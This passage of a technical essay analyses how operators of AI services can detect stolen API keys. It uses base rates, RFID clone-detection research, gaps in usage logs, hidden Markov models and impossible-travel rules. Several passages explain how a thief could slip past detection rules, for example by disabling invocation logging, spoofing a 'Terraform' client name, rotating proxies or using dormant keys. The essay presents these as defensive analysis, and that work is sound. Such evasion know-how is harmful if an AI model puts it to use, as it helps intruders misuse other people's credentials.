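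*Securing RFID systems by detecting tag cloning* (Lehtonen, Ostojic and colleagues, 2009) uses a third result, a 76% hit rate with an 8% false-alarm rate, and assumes that clones cause 1% of all card uses. It calculates that 8.4% of alarms would be true, but these rates give 8.8%. The table compares the three results for 10,000 checks.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Clones in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
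|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.3% | 2.5% | 10 | 4.6 | 250 | 1.8% |
| 63.0% | 3.7% | 10 | 6.3 | 370 | 1.7% |
| 76% | 8% | 10 | 7.6 | 799 | 0.9% |
| 76% | 8% | 100 | 76 | 792 | 8.8% |

The last two rows describe the same detector. The share of its alarms that are true is more than nine times as high in the last row only because clones are ten times as common. An AI provider that quotes this share from a trial with many planted thefts would therefore mislead its customers.

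Improving the hit rate does little to reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even if Deckard caught all 10 clones at its 2.5% false alarm rate, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be true. For half of its alarms to be true at the original hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.046%, 54 times lower.

Axelsson reached the same conclusion about programs that monitor computer systems for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. In an earlier version of the argument (Axelsson, 1999), he estimated that such a program needs a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000, and doubted that this was attainable. The support-ticket detector's rate is far higher, at about 94 false alarms per 100,000 calls.

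### Several entries from one trace

A product in Lehtonen's simulation produces about a dozen scans in its lifetime, while a busy API key can produce thousands of calls a day. This gives the operator of an AI service a way to make up for weak single alarms. Instead of judging each entry alone, the operator can ask whether the trace as a whole looks like the work of one user or two. The odds of theft after $n$ entries are

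$$\frac{P(\text{theft}\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{no theft}\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(\text{theft})}{P(\text{no theft})}\times\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_k\mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1},\text{theft})}{P(E_k\mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1},\text{no theft})}.$$

Each entry multiplies the odds by its own factor, much as the monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues multiplies its evidence value after each answer.

Deckard's first setting shows how fast this can work. The odds start at 10 to 9,990. Suppose the detector checks the same card several times, with independent results and a hit rate of 46.3% and a false alarm rate of 2.5% at each check. Each alarm then multiplies the odds by $0.463/0.025\approx18.5$, and each check without an alarm multiplies them by $0.537/0.975\approx0.55$.

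| Checks | Alarms | Probability that the card is cloned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 3 | 66% |

The assumption of independence is weakest for repeated false alarms, where it matters most. An employee who moves to another building sets off an alarm on the first day and probably another on the second. Suppose that after one false alarm the next check gives another with probability 0.5, and that after a true alarm the next check gives another with probability 0.8. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a clone by only 1.6, and the probability of a clone after two alarms is about 3%, compared with 26% if the alarms were independent.

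Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of a second user when an innocent cause is unlikely to produce them together. In the support-ticket trace, the thief sets off alarms at 09:22 and 09:31, with a normal call from Frankfurt in between. The training log contains two false alarms in three weeks. If false alarms occurred independently at that rate, about one day in 11 would have at least one, but only about one day in 235 would have two or more.

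A colleague in Singapore would still explain both alarms, so the detector should count them as one piece of evidence until someone rules that out. If the company confirms that it has nobody there, the two calls become nearly conclusive.

### The cost of revoking a key by mistake

When a false alarm occurs in a supply chain, someone opens the carton, finds that the medicine is genuine and sends it on. If an operator responds to a false alarm by revoking an API key, however, the owner's software stops immediately and doesn't work again until the owner has replaced the key everywhere it was used.

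If $p$ is the probability of theft, $L$ the loss that immediate revocation would prevent, and $C$ the cost of revoking a key that nobody has stolen, revocation is worthwhile when $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)C$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose that wrongly revoking a key costs $2,000 and stopping a thief saves $10,000. (The cost of replacing a stolen key doesn't count, because the owner would have to replace it eventually.) Revoking the key is then worthwhile only if the odds of theft exceed 0.2, a probability of about 17%. One alarm at Deckard's first setting gives a probability of only 1.8%, but two independent alarms give 26%, which is enough.

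If an operator had 10,000 keys, 10 of them stolen, and revoked every key that Deckard's first setting flagged, it would spend about $500,000 on wrong revocations to save about $46,000, at the same invented prices. If a message and a reply cost $20, asking the owners about all 254 alarms would cost only about $5,100, and even a single alarm would be reason enough to ask. This works only if the owner answers before the thief has done most of the damage.

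*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer break-ins: responding to every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. For an API key, waiting could mean lowering the spending cap after the first alarm and revoking the key only after further evidence. The operator can also issue a new key and revoke the old one once the owner has switched, which avoids an interruption but leaves the thief with access in the meantime.

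The harm from a mistake also depends on what the software is doing when the key stops working. A program that summarises support tickets can usually catch up later. An agent that pays invoices is riskier to interrupt, because it may lose access to its model between sending a payment and recording it.

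## What missing log entries do to detection

A log that loses entries can make ordinary behaviour look impossible. Suppose that in every session a company's program requests a session token (A), fetches the list of available models (B) and calls a model (C). If the log loses 5% of the B entries and nothing else, about 500 of every 10,000 honest sessions will appear as A, C instead of A, B, C.

If the analyst fitted the model of legitimate access to a complete log, the step from A to C has a probability of zero, and the detector raises about 500 false alarms. Suppose there are also ten sessions in which a thief copies the token as soon as the service issues it and immediately calls an AI model. Those calls also come directly after A, so thieves make ten of about 510 jumps from A to C, and an alarm on such a jump has only about a 2% chance of indicating a theft.

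An analyst who fits the model to a log with gaps gets a probability of 0.05 for the same jump. Lehtonen calls such a path a "ghost route" because it has a small probability in the model although nobody takes it. A threshold below 0.05 removes the 500 false alarms but misses all ten thefts, while one above 0.05 brings back all 510 alarms. No threshold can separate the thefts from the false alarms, because honest jumps and jumps caused by theft have the same transition probability.

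The loss rate also limits how strongly a jump can indicate misuse. At a loss rate of 5%, the jump's probability is at most 1 under misuse and 0.05 under legitimate use, so by Bayes' rule it can multiply the odds of misuse by at most 20. At a loss rate of 1%, the limit is 100. Where nothing is logged, the jump is not evidence of misuse. Zanetti, Capkun and Juels warn in *Tailing RFID Tags for Clone Detection* that attackers can inject cloned goods undetected in such "blind zones" of a supply chain.

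### Inserting the missing entry

Lehtonen's remedy is a filter that repairs the trace before the detector checks it. The filter looks at each pair of neighbouring entries and acts only if the transition between them has a probability below a set maximum, since a common transition needs no explanation. The time between the two entries must also exceed a set minimum, so that another entry could fit in. The filter then tries routes with an extra entry in the middle and calculates the geometric mean of their transition probabilities,

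$$(P_1P_2\cdots P_n)^{1/n}.$$

It inserts the extra entry if this geometric mean is above a third threshold. The geometric mean allows a fair comparison between short and long routes, whereas a plain product would shrink with every added step. Lehtonen chose the three thresholds by trial and thought better values were possible.

In the example, suppose the filter acts on transitions that have a probability below 0.1 and take at least two seconds, and requires a geometric mean of at least 0.5. An honest session shows A and then C three seconds later. In the log with gaps, the step from A to B has a probability of 0.95 and the step from B to C has a probability of 1, so their geometric mean is about 0.97. The filter therefore inserts B, and the detector finds two common transitions and raises no alarm.

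A thief who waits three seconds gets the same treatment, so the time threshold is easy to get around. It does catch some thieves who act faster, such as one whose script calls the model within half a second, which is too soon for B to have happened.

### How the filter did in simulation

After training the model on 1,000 traces, Lehtonen first tried the filter on his simulated medicine supply chain without clones (Test 1). The read rate is the share of passing products that a reader records. The last two columns show the scans still missing when the filter could add one entry, or up to two in a row, between existing scans.

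| Read rate | Missing scans, no filter | Filter adds one | Filter adds up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 160 | 23 | 23 |
| 99% | 1,392 | 246 | 228 |
| 95% | 6,875 | 1,541 | 1,207 |
| 90% | 13,920 | 4,262 | 2,821 |

At a 99% read rate, the filter cut the number of missing scans from 1,392 to 228, about what readers with a 99.84% read rate would miss. The option of adding two entries makes little difference at that rate, because only about 2% of missing scans have another missing scan next to them. At a 90% read rate, about 19% do, and the option fills in a third of the scans that were still missing.

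Even with very good readers, the filter failed to restore about 14% of the missing scans. One likely reason is that it only inserts entries between two existing ones, so it can't restore the last scan of a trace and probably can't restore the first. With about 13 scans per product, the first and last make up roughly 15% of the total.

Test 1 could not show how often the filter excuses a clone, because it included no clones. Test 4 put them back, with a 99% read rate and 300 training traces. When Lehtonen allowed no false alarms, the location rule caught no clones without the filter. Presumably some genuine boxes made jumps that had never occurred in training, so those jumps had a probability of zero, like the clones' jumps. With the filter, the rule caught about 80% of the clones at the same false alarm rate. At small false alarm rates, the filter raised the probability that an alarm came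 from a counterfeit from about 30% to about 80%.

Lehtonen found that in rare cases the filter had caused a miss by inserting an entry just before a clone's first scan, as when the thief jumps from A to C. Such misses were probably rare because few randomly chosen places are exactly one lost scan ahead of the genuine box, so the 80% applies to counterfeiters who don't know where readers often fail.

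Gaps also increase the amount of training history the model needs. In Test 3, Lehtonen varied the training set between 50 and 1,000 traces. With 0.1% of scans missing, a small set was enough. With 1% missing, detection became more reliable as the set grew, because the model can account for a ghost route only if the training set contains it. If every box passes a reader that misses 1% of them, the chance that 50 training traces contain no example of that reader's ghost route is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. With 300 traces, it is about 5%. The same arithmetic should apply to an API key with 50 sessions of history, although nobody appears to have tested this.

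### Summing over the possible gaps

The filter either inserts an entry or leaves the trace alone, and an inserted entry then counts as if the reader had recorded it. A hidden Markov model doesn't require this choice. It represents a process that moves through states the analyst can't observe directly, and each state may or may not leave an entry. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of states that could have produced the log.

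Let $P_{xy}$ be the true probability that a user goes from $x$ to $y$, and $m_x$ the probability that the log loses an entry at $x$. If the log never loses an entry at C, the probability that C is the next logged entry after A is

$$P_{AC}+\sum_x P_{Ax}\,m_x\,P_{xC}+\sum_{x,y}P_{Ax}\,m_x\,P_{xy}\,m_y\,P_{yC}+\cdots$$

The first term covers a direct step, the next covers one missing entry, and so on. In the example nobody steps directly from A to C, and a single missing entry at B is the only other possibility:

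$$0+(1\times0.05\times1)+0=0.05.$$

The sum also gives the thief's jump a probability of 0.05, so it doesn't separate thieves from honest users any better than before. But it preserves how unusual the jump was, which the filter discards. If losses are independent, an honest program will lose its B entry in three given consecutive sessions with a probability of $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. The filter would accept each session separately and so fail to detect the run.

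Later entries can also expose the thief. After the stolen call, the genuine program still fetches its list and calls the model, so the log shows A, C, B, C, or A, C, C if the B entry is lost. In this example, one honest session cannot produce either sequence, however many B entries are missing. Allowing for gaps therefore delays the alarm by one entry, provided the genuine program continues. Theft would be harder to detect in real sessions with several model calls.

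Some methods combine guessing and summing. *Estimating Discrete Markov Models From Various Incomplete Data Schemes* (2010) treats the missing states as extra unknowns. Its algorithm fills them in at random according to their probabilities, estimates the model from the completed data, and repeats both steps. Baba used a hidden Markov model to recover missing readings from indoor RFID systems.

All of this is harder when the analyst doesn't know where the gaps are. *Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (Perets, Kozdoba and Mannor, 2022) studies this problem and mentions incomplete records of cyber-attacks as one example. It shows that if every state has the same loss rate and the states are otherwise visible, a log with gaps still follows a first-order Markov model, but with different transition probabilities. Counting transitions in that log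 gives the same result as the sum over gaps. The sum is therefore most useful when the loss rate changes. If the log starts losing 20% of B entries, the analyst can put 0.20 into the formula without waiting for new training data.

You usually can't tell a log's loss rate from the log itself. If 5% of sessions show A and then C, perhaps every user visits B and the log loses 5% of those visits, or perhaps the log is complete and 5% of users skip B. Perets and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that each assumed loss rate leads to a different version of the true model and that the data can't show which is right. If A and B alternate strictly in a long log, for example, it can't have lost many single entries at random, because each loss would leave two As or two Bs side by side. For most logs, though, the loss rate has to come from another source.

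Perets and colleagues found that their best method, given the correct loss rate, recovered the transition probabilities as well as a method given the position of every gap. Ignoring the gaps worked badly when half the entries were missing. They tested this mostly on artificial sequences, and measured how well they could reconstruct a process rather than how well a detector finds an intruder. Their method also assumes that losses are independent. Its advantage shrank as more losses came in runs, and eventually ignoring the gaps worked slightly better. Usage logs may have long runs of missing entries, because a broken collector can lose everything for hours.

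### Random, explainable and informative gaps

So far we have assumed that the log loses honest and stolen entries equally often, which is what makes the gaps ignorable. Whether that assumption holds depends on why entries are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, building on Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Missingness is random if every entry has the same chance of being lost. It is explainable if the chance depends only on things the analyst can still see, such as the hour or the server. It is informative if the chance depends on what the missing entry would have contained.

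Pandolfi (2023), citing Rubin among others, calls missingness "informative" when it depends on the unobserved responses. *State dependent missingness in hidden Markov models* gives a medical example. If patients who react badly to a drug leave the trial, the remaining results make the drug look better than it is.

Hidden Markov models need one more condition. *Hidden Markov models for alcoholism treatment trial data* (2010) assumes that, given the observed data, missingness is also independent of the patients' hidden states. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) gives a similar condition for a broader class of models. In a usage log, the hidden state is whether a second user is active, so an analyst may ignore the gaps only if a second user's activity does not affect how likely gaps are.

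(Perets and colleagues use the word differently. They call gaps ignorable when every state has the same loss rate. The losses at B fail their test, because A and C lose nothing, but they are ignorable in the sense used here as long as thieves' B entries go missing just as often as honest ones.)

An analyst who suspects that gaps in the log are informative can include them in the model. In the simulations in *Ignorable and non-ignorable missing data in hidden Markov models* (2021), letting the loss rate depend on the hidden state reduced bias when the loss rate did depend on it, and did not reduce accuracy when data were missing at random. But when the loss rate depended on time instead, a model that allowed only for hidden states gave biased results. A detector that used such a model on usage logs might misclassify an ordinary outage as an intrusion, so it would also need to account for outages.

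### Accidental losses

Microsoft had a long outage of this kind in September 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for the company's log collection service triggered a bug in the software that uploads log data. The losses began late on 2 September. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September but needed two more weeks to introduce a workaround. Restarting the software periodically was only partly effective, and some of the data is permanently lost.

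The affected records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and alerts from its security product Sentinel. Business Insider quotes a customer notice that gives the dates as 2 to 19 September, while Mitiga's *How missing logs impact cloud security* lists gaps in Sentinel and the monitoring service Azure Monitor until 3 October. Customers can also set up Azure Monitor to collect logs of calls to hosted models, so some of those logs may be missing too, although Microsoft's list doesn't name its OpenAI service.

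Microsoft told customers that the failure was unrelated to a security compromise. If so, a software bug determined when the gaps occurred, and anyone who knows the dates can allow for them. An analyst who didn't know the dates would have seen many strange jumps in two weeks.

An accident can still remove the log details most useful for detecting attackers. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024) reprints a notice about another failure, between 19 June and 29 July 2024. After a configuration change, some customers' sign-in logs no longer showed the final error results for some second-factor sign-in attempts. A thief who has the password but not the second factor probably produces more of these errors than the owner does, so the missing details would have come disproportionately from attackers.

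Heavy traffic can have a similar effect. Microsoft says its resource logs, which record operations within a cloud service, can lose entries. According to a Microsoft post, the service that receives forwarded logs slows or rejects data when a customer exceeds its capacity. A thief who makes thousands of calls an hour could exceed this limit unintentionally. The owner can still explain these gaps if a separate counter records the traffic volume.

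### Logs that nobody switched on

Many gaps exist simply because no one turned the log on. As of September 2026, AWS leaves Bedrock's invocation log off by default, and customers have to turn it on separately for each account and region (a group of datacenters in one part of the world). A company that logs its calls in Frankfurt may have no invocation log for Singapore. If all its own software runs in Frankfurt, every unlogged call in Singapore is the thief's. Calls to Bedrock endpoints that the invocation log doesn't cover can also all be the thief's.

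Azure also doesn't collect resource logs until the customer turns them on, and Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor* tells customers to create a separate setting for each resource. A company that adds a second model deployment in a hurry can easily forget to create one.

Logging that covers only the regions where the owner expects to work loses few of the owner's entries and many of the thief's. Whether an entry is missing therefore depends partly on who made the request, even though the provider treats every customer alike and the cause is an overlooked old setting rather than tampering. To avoid this, the owner can turn on logging in every region where the credential works, or block the credential in regions the company doesn't use.

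Logs can also be missing because a customer didn't pay for them. Help Net Security reports that in 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email accounts of American organisations and government agencies. Some of the logs that might have revealed the intrusion earlier were available only to customers with a premium licence. After criticism, Microsoft opened these logs to government agencies at every licence tier and extended the default storage period from 90 to 180 days. Even with 180 days of storage, if a theft is discovered after seven months, the entries from its first weeks are gone, and so are the earlier entries an analyst would compare them with.

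### Gaps made by an intruder

An intruder with enough permissions can check whether logging is on and turn it off before calling a model. This is the clearest case of an informative gap, since the entries are missing because they would have recorded misuse. A credential that can only call models shouldn't allow this, so the risk comes mainly from stolen administrator accounts and keys with unnecessary permissions.

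Turning off a log usually leaves an entry in another one. The security company Elastic publishes a detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, that searches AWS's general audit trail and raises an alert when someone deletes or changes the invocation log's settings. Administrators also do this for legitimate reasons, such as moving the log to a new storage location. Elastic advises checking whether the AWS customer would expect such a change from that user, client software and network address, and whether the customer still owns the log's storage location.

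The audit trail helps only if the intruder can't alter it too. AWS delivers the invocation log only to storage in the same account and region, so an intruder who controls the account may be able to access both the settings and the stored entries. The owner can reduce this risk by regularly copying the logs to an account with different administrators.

### A gap as an event

A detector that skips gaps in the log treats them as equally likely with and without an intruder. If they aren't, a gap changes the odds of misuse, just as a log entry does.

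Suppose an intruder is active on 1 day in 1,000, and the log has a gap on 30% of those days and on 1% of all other days. A gap multiplies the odds of an intruder by 30, but this raises the probability from 0.1% to only about 2.9%, because nearly all gaps are still accidents.

But the operator can look for an explanation. Suppose the provider's outage notices and the company's own maintenance records explain nine out of ten accidental gaps and none of those an intruder causes. Unexplained accidental gaps then occur on only 0.1% of ordinary days, and an unexplained gap multiplies the odds of an intruder by 300, raising the probability to about 23%. In the earlier example, revoking a key was worthwhile at 17%, so a phone call is justified here.

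These numbers are invented, and no published figures seem to exist for how often intruders leave gaps in AI usage logs. The calculation still shows why outage notices are worth collecting. It also shows that an operator who accepts "probably an outage" as an explanation will dismiss some of the intruder's gaps too, leaving fewer of them among the unexplained gaps.

The operator also has to notice the gap. This is easy for a job that runs every fifteen minutes, because a missing 10:00 entry stands out. For irregular traffic, the operator can send a small test call every five minutes and check that each one reaches the log. Test calls reveal a logging outage quickly, but they would not reveal selective deletion by someone who keeps the test entries.

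### What bills and counters can recover

Comparing the log with an independent count of calls shows how many entries are missing. AWS says Bedrock customers can track the number of model calls and tokens through its monitoring service, separately from the invocation log. On Azure, Microsoft automatically collects numerical metrics at regular intervals, even if the customer hasn't turned on resource logs. The monthly bill gives similar information less precisely.

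Suppose that the support-ticket company compares its log for one month with the provider's counter.

| | Calls | Input tokens | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | 3,000 | 6,300,000 | 2,100 |
| Provider's counter | 3,100 | 7,500,000 | 2,419 |
| Missing from the log | 100 | 1,200,000 | 12,000 |

The loss rate is 100 in 3,100, or about 3.2%. The sum over gaps requires this rate as outside information, and one of the methods from Perets and colleagues can use the true number of entries directly.

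The last column tests whether the gaps can be ignored. If the log had lost calls at random, the missing ones would average about 2,100 tokens, like the rest. They average 12,000, so the log has lost unusually long calls. An intruder could be the cause, or the logging system may fail on long prompts. The company can check by sending a few long prompts and seeing whether they appear in the log. Matching averages would be weaker evidence for random loss than this difference is against it, because a thief can send prompts of ordinary length.

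If the counter gives hourly figures, the company can also see when the missing calls took place. A hundred long calls between two and four in the morning would look more suspicious than three or four a day. A counter doesn't record the order of the calls or the addresses they came from, so the analyst still can't calculate their transition probabilities.

This doesn't work if the counter takes its numbers from the log. Mitiga reports that during the September 2024 outage, missing logs from a Microsoft service for signing software led to under-billing, so a customer who compared the bill with the log might have found no difference. Before relying on a bill, an operator should find out what data the provider uses to calculate it.

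The company's own count is even more independent. If its server recorded sending 3,020 calls and the provider counted 3,100, the server's record is missing 80 calls. This comparison doesn't need an access model, and it works even if the provider's usage log was off all month. Some of the 80 may be retries, since a program that gives up on a slow request and sends it again may count one call where the provider counts two. The rest came from another user of the key, who could be a thief or a colleague.

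## Does each credential have a single, continuing user?

If a scanner in Hamburg reads the serial number on a box of medicine and a scanner in Osaka reads the same number ten minutes later, two tags must carry that number, because no box can travel that far in ten minutes. Drawing this conclusion requires knowing only how fast a box could travel, not how the genuine one usually does.

The argument still depends on two premises from the first section. Only one genuine box can have that number (exclusivity), and that box must still be being scanned when the copy appears (continued activity). Both are fairly safe assumptions for medicine on its way to a hospital, but they often fail for an API key.

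### Shortest times between readers

RFID researchers call such a pair of scans a spatiotemporal collision. Huang, Zhang and Feng (2020), in *ACD*, built a detector on this idea that needs only the scan log. They start with a log that they assume contains no clones, and take the shortest recorded time between each pair of neighbouring readers. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes in a network, then extends these times to all pairs. For every pair of readers $i$ and $j$ and every possible stop $k$ between them, it replaces the time $d_{ij}$ with

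$$\min(d_{ij},\;d_{ik}+d_{kj}).$$

If the quickest trip from reader A to reader B took 10 minutes and the quickest from B to reader C took 5, the minimum travel time from A to C is 15 minutes, unless the log contains a faster route. The detector raises an alarm when the time between consecutive scans of one tag is shorter than the minimum for those two readers. In one of the paper's examples, the scans are 2 seconds apart and the minimum is 85 seconds.

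Lost scans do less harm here than in the transition model. If the reader at B misses a genuine tag, the log has A followed by C, but the trip still took at least 15 minutes, so there is no false alarm. The minimum times are the weaker part, because a genuine tag that takes a shortcut nobody used in the training log will look like a clone.

Huang and colleagues tested the detector in an office of about 500 m². Volunteers first carried 1,000 tagged documents past the antennas to establish the normal times. The researchers then cloned 100 of the tags, and one team walked around with originals while another did the same with the clones. On average, 98.7% of alarms were true, and the hit rate reached 96%.

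These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made sure that originals and clones were in the office during the same period, which guaranteed continued activity. Clones were also common. The paper doesn't specify whether its figures count tags or scans, but if they count tags and a tenth of the tags had clones, the false alarm rate was about 0.14%. At that rate, with 10 clones among 10,000 tags, the detector would raise about 14 false alarms and fewer than 10 true ones.

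Performance dropped when the researchers added an eighth antenna close to two others. Neighbouring antennas could both detect a tag between them almost at once, so it seemed to be in two places. Huang and colleagues also took data from a trade fair with about 10,000 tags and added 100 simulated clones. They first describe the accuracy there as similar, but later report that precision and hit rate fell significantly. Tag readers had missed many tags in the crowd, and visitors had ignored the one-way route.

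### Impossible travel

In the 1990s, thieves cloned mobile phones by copying two identification numbers that each phone broadcast without encryption. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes how phone companies could find the clones. Each pair of numbers belonged to one customer, so companies could look for calls that overlapped in time. They could also look for consecutive calls made too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time, such as a call from New York followed 20 minutes later by one from Los Angeles.

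Security teams now apply the speed check to sign-ins and call it impossible travel. Elastic's detection rule *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026) raises an alert when one user signs in from places at least 500 km apart within 90 minutes and would have had to travel at 800 km/h or more. It compares all the regions the user signed in from during that period, so it also catches a user who seems to go from Frankfurt to Singapore and back.

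The published rule measures time in whole minutes and calculates no speed if the two regions first appear less than a minute apart, so it may miss the most blatant overlap. It also skips users who appear in more than five regions, so a thief could avoid detection by constantly switching between proxy servers. A simpler rule, Elastic's *AWS IAM User Console Login from Multiple Geolocations* (2026), flags sign-ins from two or more countries within a short time. An employee near a border might trigger it by changing networks.

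Neither rule helps with a stolen API key, because the thief never signs in. Elastic also restricts the Entra rule to sign-ins by people. When software renews a token in the background, the request often comes from a cloud region unrelated to the user's location.

Network addresses can be misleading even when the user is a person. The Microsoft blog post *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022) gives the example of an employee who works at home with a VPN (virtual private network, which sends traffic through a server elsewhere). The laptop's Office traffic comes from the home network's address, its GitHub traffic comes through the VPN in another country, and the employee's phone switches between home Wi-Fi and the mobile network.

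Microsoft therefore compares each visit with the user's past behaviour and checks whether the user passed a second factor or used a registered device. It ignores failed log-ins and addresses of VPN services and cloud providers, because these don't show where the user is. According to assafyatziv, such changes cut false positives by almost 75%. But a company's software often calls a model from a cloud provider's address, and a thief can easily rent a server from such a provider. If the support-ticket company used Microsoft's check on its API key, it would discard the addresses of both the server in Frankfurt and a rented server in Singapore.

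### Software in several places at once

A busy company runs several identical copies of a program, called replicas, which may all use one API key. An autoscaler starts and stops them as demand changes. Even a single program can send hundreds of requests at once, so overlapping calls, which were a clear sign of a cloned phone, are normal for an API key.

If one region has no spare capacity, the company may route some of its traffic through another continent. A dozen people on a team may share one key. One developer may start ten agents at once, some on a laptop and others on rented servers.

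Gateways can instead hide collisions, because the model provider sees one address for all the users whose requests a gateway passes on. A thief who gets into the company's network or VPN can call from that same address. The operator can still run the check on the gateway's log if that log records where each request came from.

Elastic also has a rule for AWS credentials, *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses*, which can cover keys that never go through a sign-in. It alerts only if a key is used from at least two addresses, two networks and two cities within half an hour. Elastic warns that automation running around the world can make one user appear at many addresses. In early 2026, the rule was still producing about 2,000 alerts a day after several rounds of tuning, according to the developer imays11 (2026), in *[Rule Tuning] AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses*. Calculating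 a false alarm rate would require knowing how many keys the rule was watching and how many alerts were true, but few teams could investigate 2,000 alerts a day.

Exceptions reduce the number of alerts but also help thieves. The rule ignores calls from one of Amazon's own networks, where a thief can rent a server. It also ignores client software whose name includes "Terraform", a common tool for managing servers, and a thief can send that name with any request. Another condition matters more for AI services, because the rule alerts only if the key has used more than one AWS service in that half hour. If the owner and the thief both only call models, it never alerts.

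If the operator knows how many instances should be running, part of the physical argument still applies. If there are three authorised instances and they stay where they are, calls from four distant cities within a minute prove that there is a fourth. But whenever one of the three is idle, a thief can make calls without raising the count above three.

### An autoscaled service that looks like a theft

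Suppose the support-ticket company replaces its fifteen-minute job with a service that summarises tickets as they arrive. The log then shows calls from Frankfurt at 14:00 and 14:04 and from Singapore at 14:02 and 14:05. All four use the same key and Python library, and their prompts are about 2,000 tokens long. The autoscaler may have started a second replica in Singapore at 14:01, or someone may have copied the service and its key and be running it on a rented server there.

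An autoscaler can leave the same log entries as a thief. Suppose that before the autoscaler began making calls from a second location, overlapping calls from two distant places occurred on 0.1% of ordinary days and 90% of days with an active thief. An overlap then multiplied the odds of theft by 900. If the autoscaler now causes an overlap on 20% of ordinary days, an overlap multiplies those odds by only 4.5. With a thief active on one day in 1,000, the probability of theft after an overlap falls from 47% to about 0.45%.

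### One credential per instance

The company can make each credential exclusive again by issuing every replica its own at startup, valid for perhaps an hour. It also keeps a register of which instance holds each credential, where that instance runs, and when it started and stopped. In the table, K is the old shared key, and R1 and R2 are the credentials of two replicas.

| Time | Source | Shared key, either explanation | Separate credentials, second replica | Separate credentials, stolen copy |
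|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Frankfurt | K | R1 | R1 |
| 14:02 | Singapore | K | R2 | R1 |
| 14:04 | Frankfurt | K | R1 | R1 |
| 14:05 | Singapore | K | R2 | R1 |

A genuine second replica calls with R2, and the register shows that R2 has been running in Singapore since 14:01. A copy of the first replica calls with R1, which should only appear in Frankfurt. The copy also stops working when R1 expires unless it gets a replacement, so the service that issues credentials has to check which machine is requesting one.

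AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, does a similar check for virtual servers. According to AWS, it reports when an outside host tries to use temporary credentials created on a customer's server. A later extension also reports use from another AWS account, with a higher severity if that account isn't linked to the customer's (AWS, 2022). Because the extension compares accounts, it would presumably miss credentials copied to another server in the same account.

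Most legitimate workloads on Bedrock use short-lived credentials, according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, although developers may still test models with long-term keys. Even a short-lived credential may not have a single user, since ten replicas can share one.

Running such a system takes work. If 200 replicas each need a new credential every hour, the company issues 4,800 a day, and an hour-long outage of the issuing service stops all 200 replicas. The company must also register each replica the autoscaler adds before that replica calls a model, or the call will cause a false alarm.

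Some companies also add a policy that rejects the credentials when they are used outside the company's network. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) explains that a company then needs a private connection to every AWS service its servers use, or an exemption for each service without one. Otherwise the policy will deny the company's own calls. GuardDuty also flags legitimate traffic as theft when it leaves through a gateway on the company's premises. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* suggests archiving these alerts automatically, but that could also hide alerts about a thief using the same gateway.

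Short-lived credentials also leave little history to learn from. A job that runs every fifteen minutes makes about four calls in an hour, far too few to train a model. The operator would have to train a single model on all instances of the same service, as Lehtonen did with boxes. This works only if the instances behave alike.

The arrangement fails if a thief can add entries to the register, because the clone then has its own properly issued credential. The operator could look for such a clone by comparing the register with the autoscaler's record of the instances it started.

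### When the genuine user has stopped

A collision needs a call from the owner as well as one from the thief. Suppose the owner makes $r$ calls a day at random times, and a thief makes one call from a city that is $w$ days' travel away. The owner's nearest call may come before or after the thief's, so the probability of a collision is

$$1-e^{-2rw}.$$

For cities five hours apart by air, the chance that a thief's call falls within five hours of one of the owner's is about 98% if the owner makes ten calls a day, 1.4% if the owner makes one a month, and zero if the owner has stopped. Fawcett and Provost found the same weakness in the phone checks, since customers who use their phones only in emergencies rarely make a call close in time to a thief's.

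The original support-ticket job is much better protected. It runs every fifteen minutes, so every stolen call comes within seven and a half minutes of a genuine one. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 100 km in that time, so any thief more than 100 km from the job will cause a collision, as long as the job doesn't skip a run and the logged locations are correct.

Many keys aren't used by any such regular job. A company may still have working keys from a trial that ended last year, an agent it has since replaced, or an employee who has left. Lehtonen uses the term "trace hijacking" for the equivalent problem in supply chains, where a clone takes over the number of a product that has already passed its last reader. His simulation doesn't measure this risk, because it covers only clones that are in the supply chain at the same time as the originals. He puts the probability that a genuine building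 access card appears again at about 99%, so the risk there looks small for an average attack, but he warns that an attacker who knows the system would exploit the gap deliberately. A thief who resells model access and wants a key that lasts has good reason to choose a dormant one.

The access model can still flag the thief's first call. If a key goes unused for seven months and is then used to call a large model from a new country, both the wait and the route are improbable. Fawcett and Provost report that comparing calls with a customer's past behaviour often works well for people who make few calls, because anything unusual stands out. But an engineer who reopens an old project could also be flagged, because they may have a new laptop, new client software and a newer model. If the owner has stopped using the key for good, the log will contain no later calls from the owner that conflict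 with the thief's.

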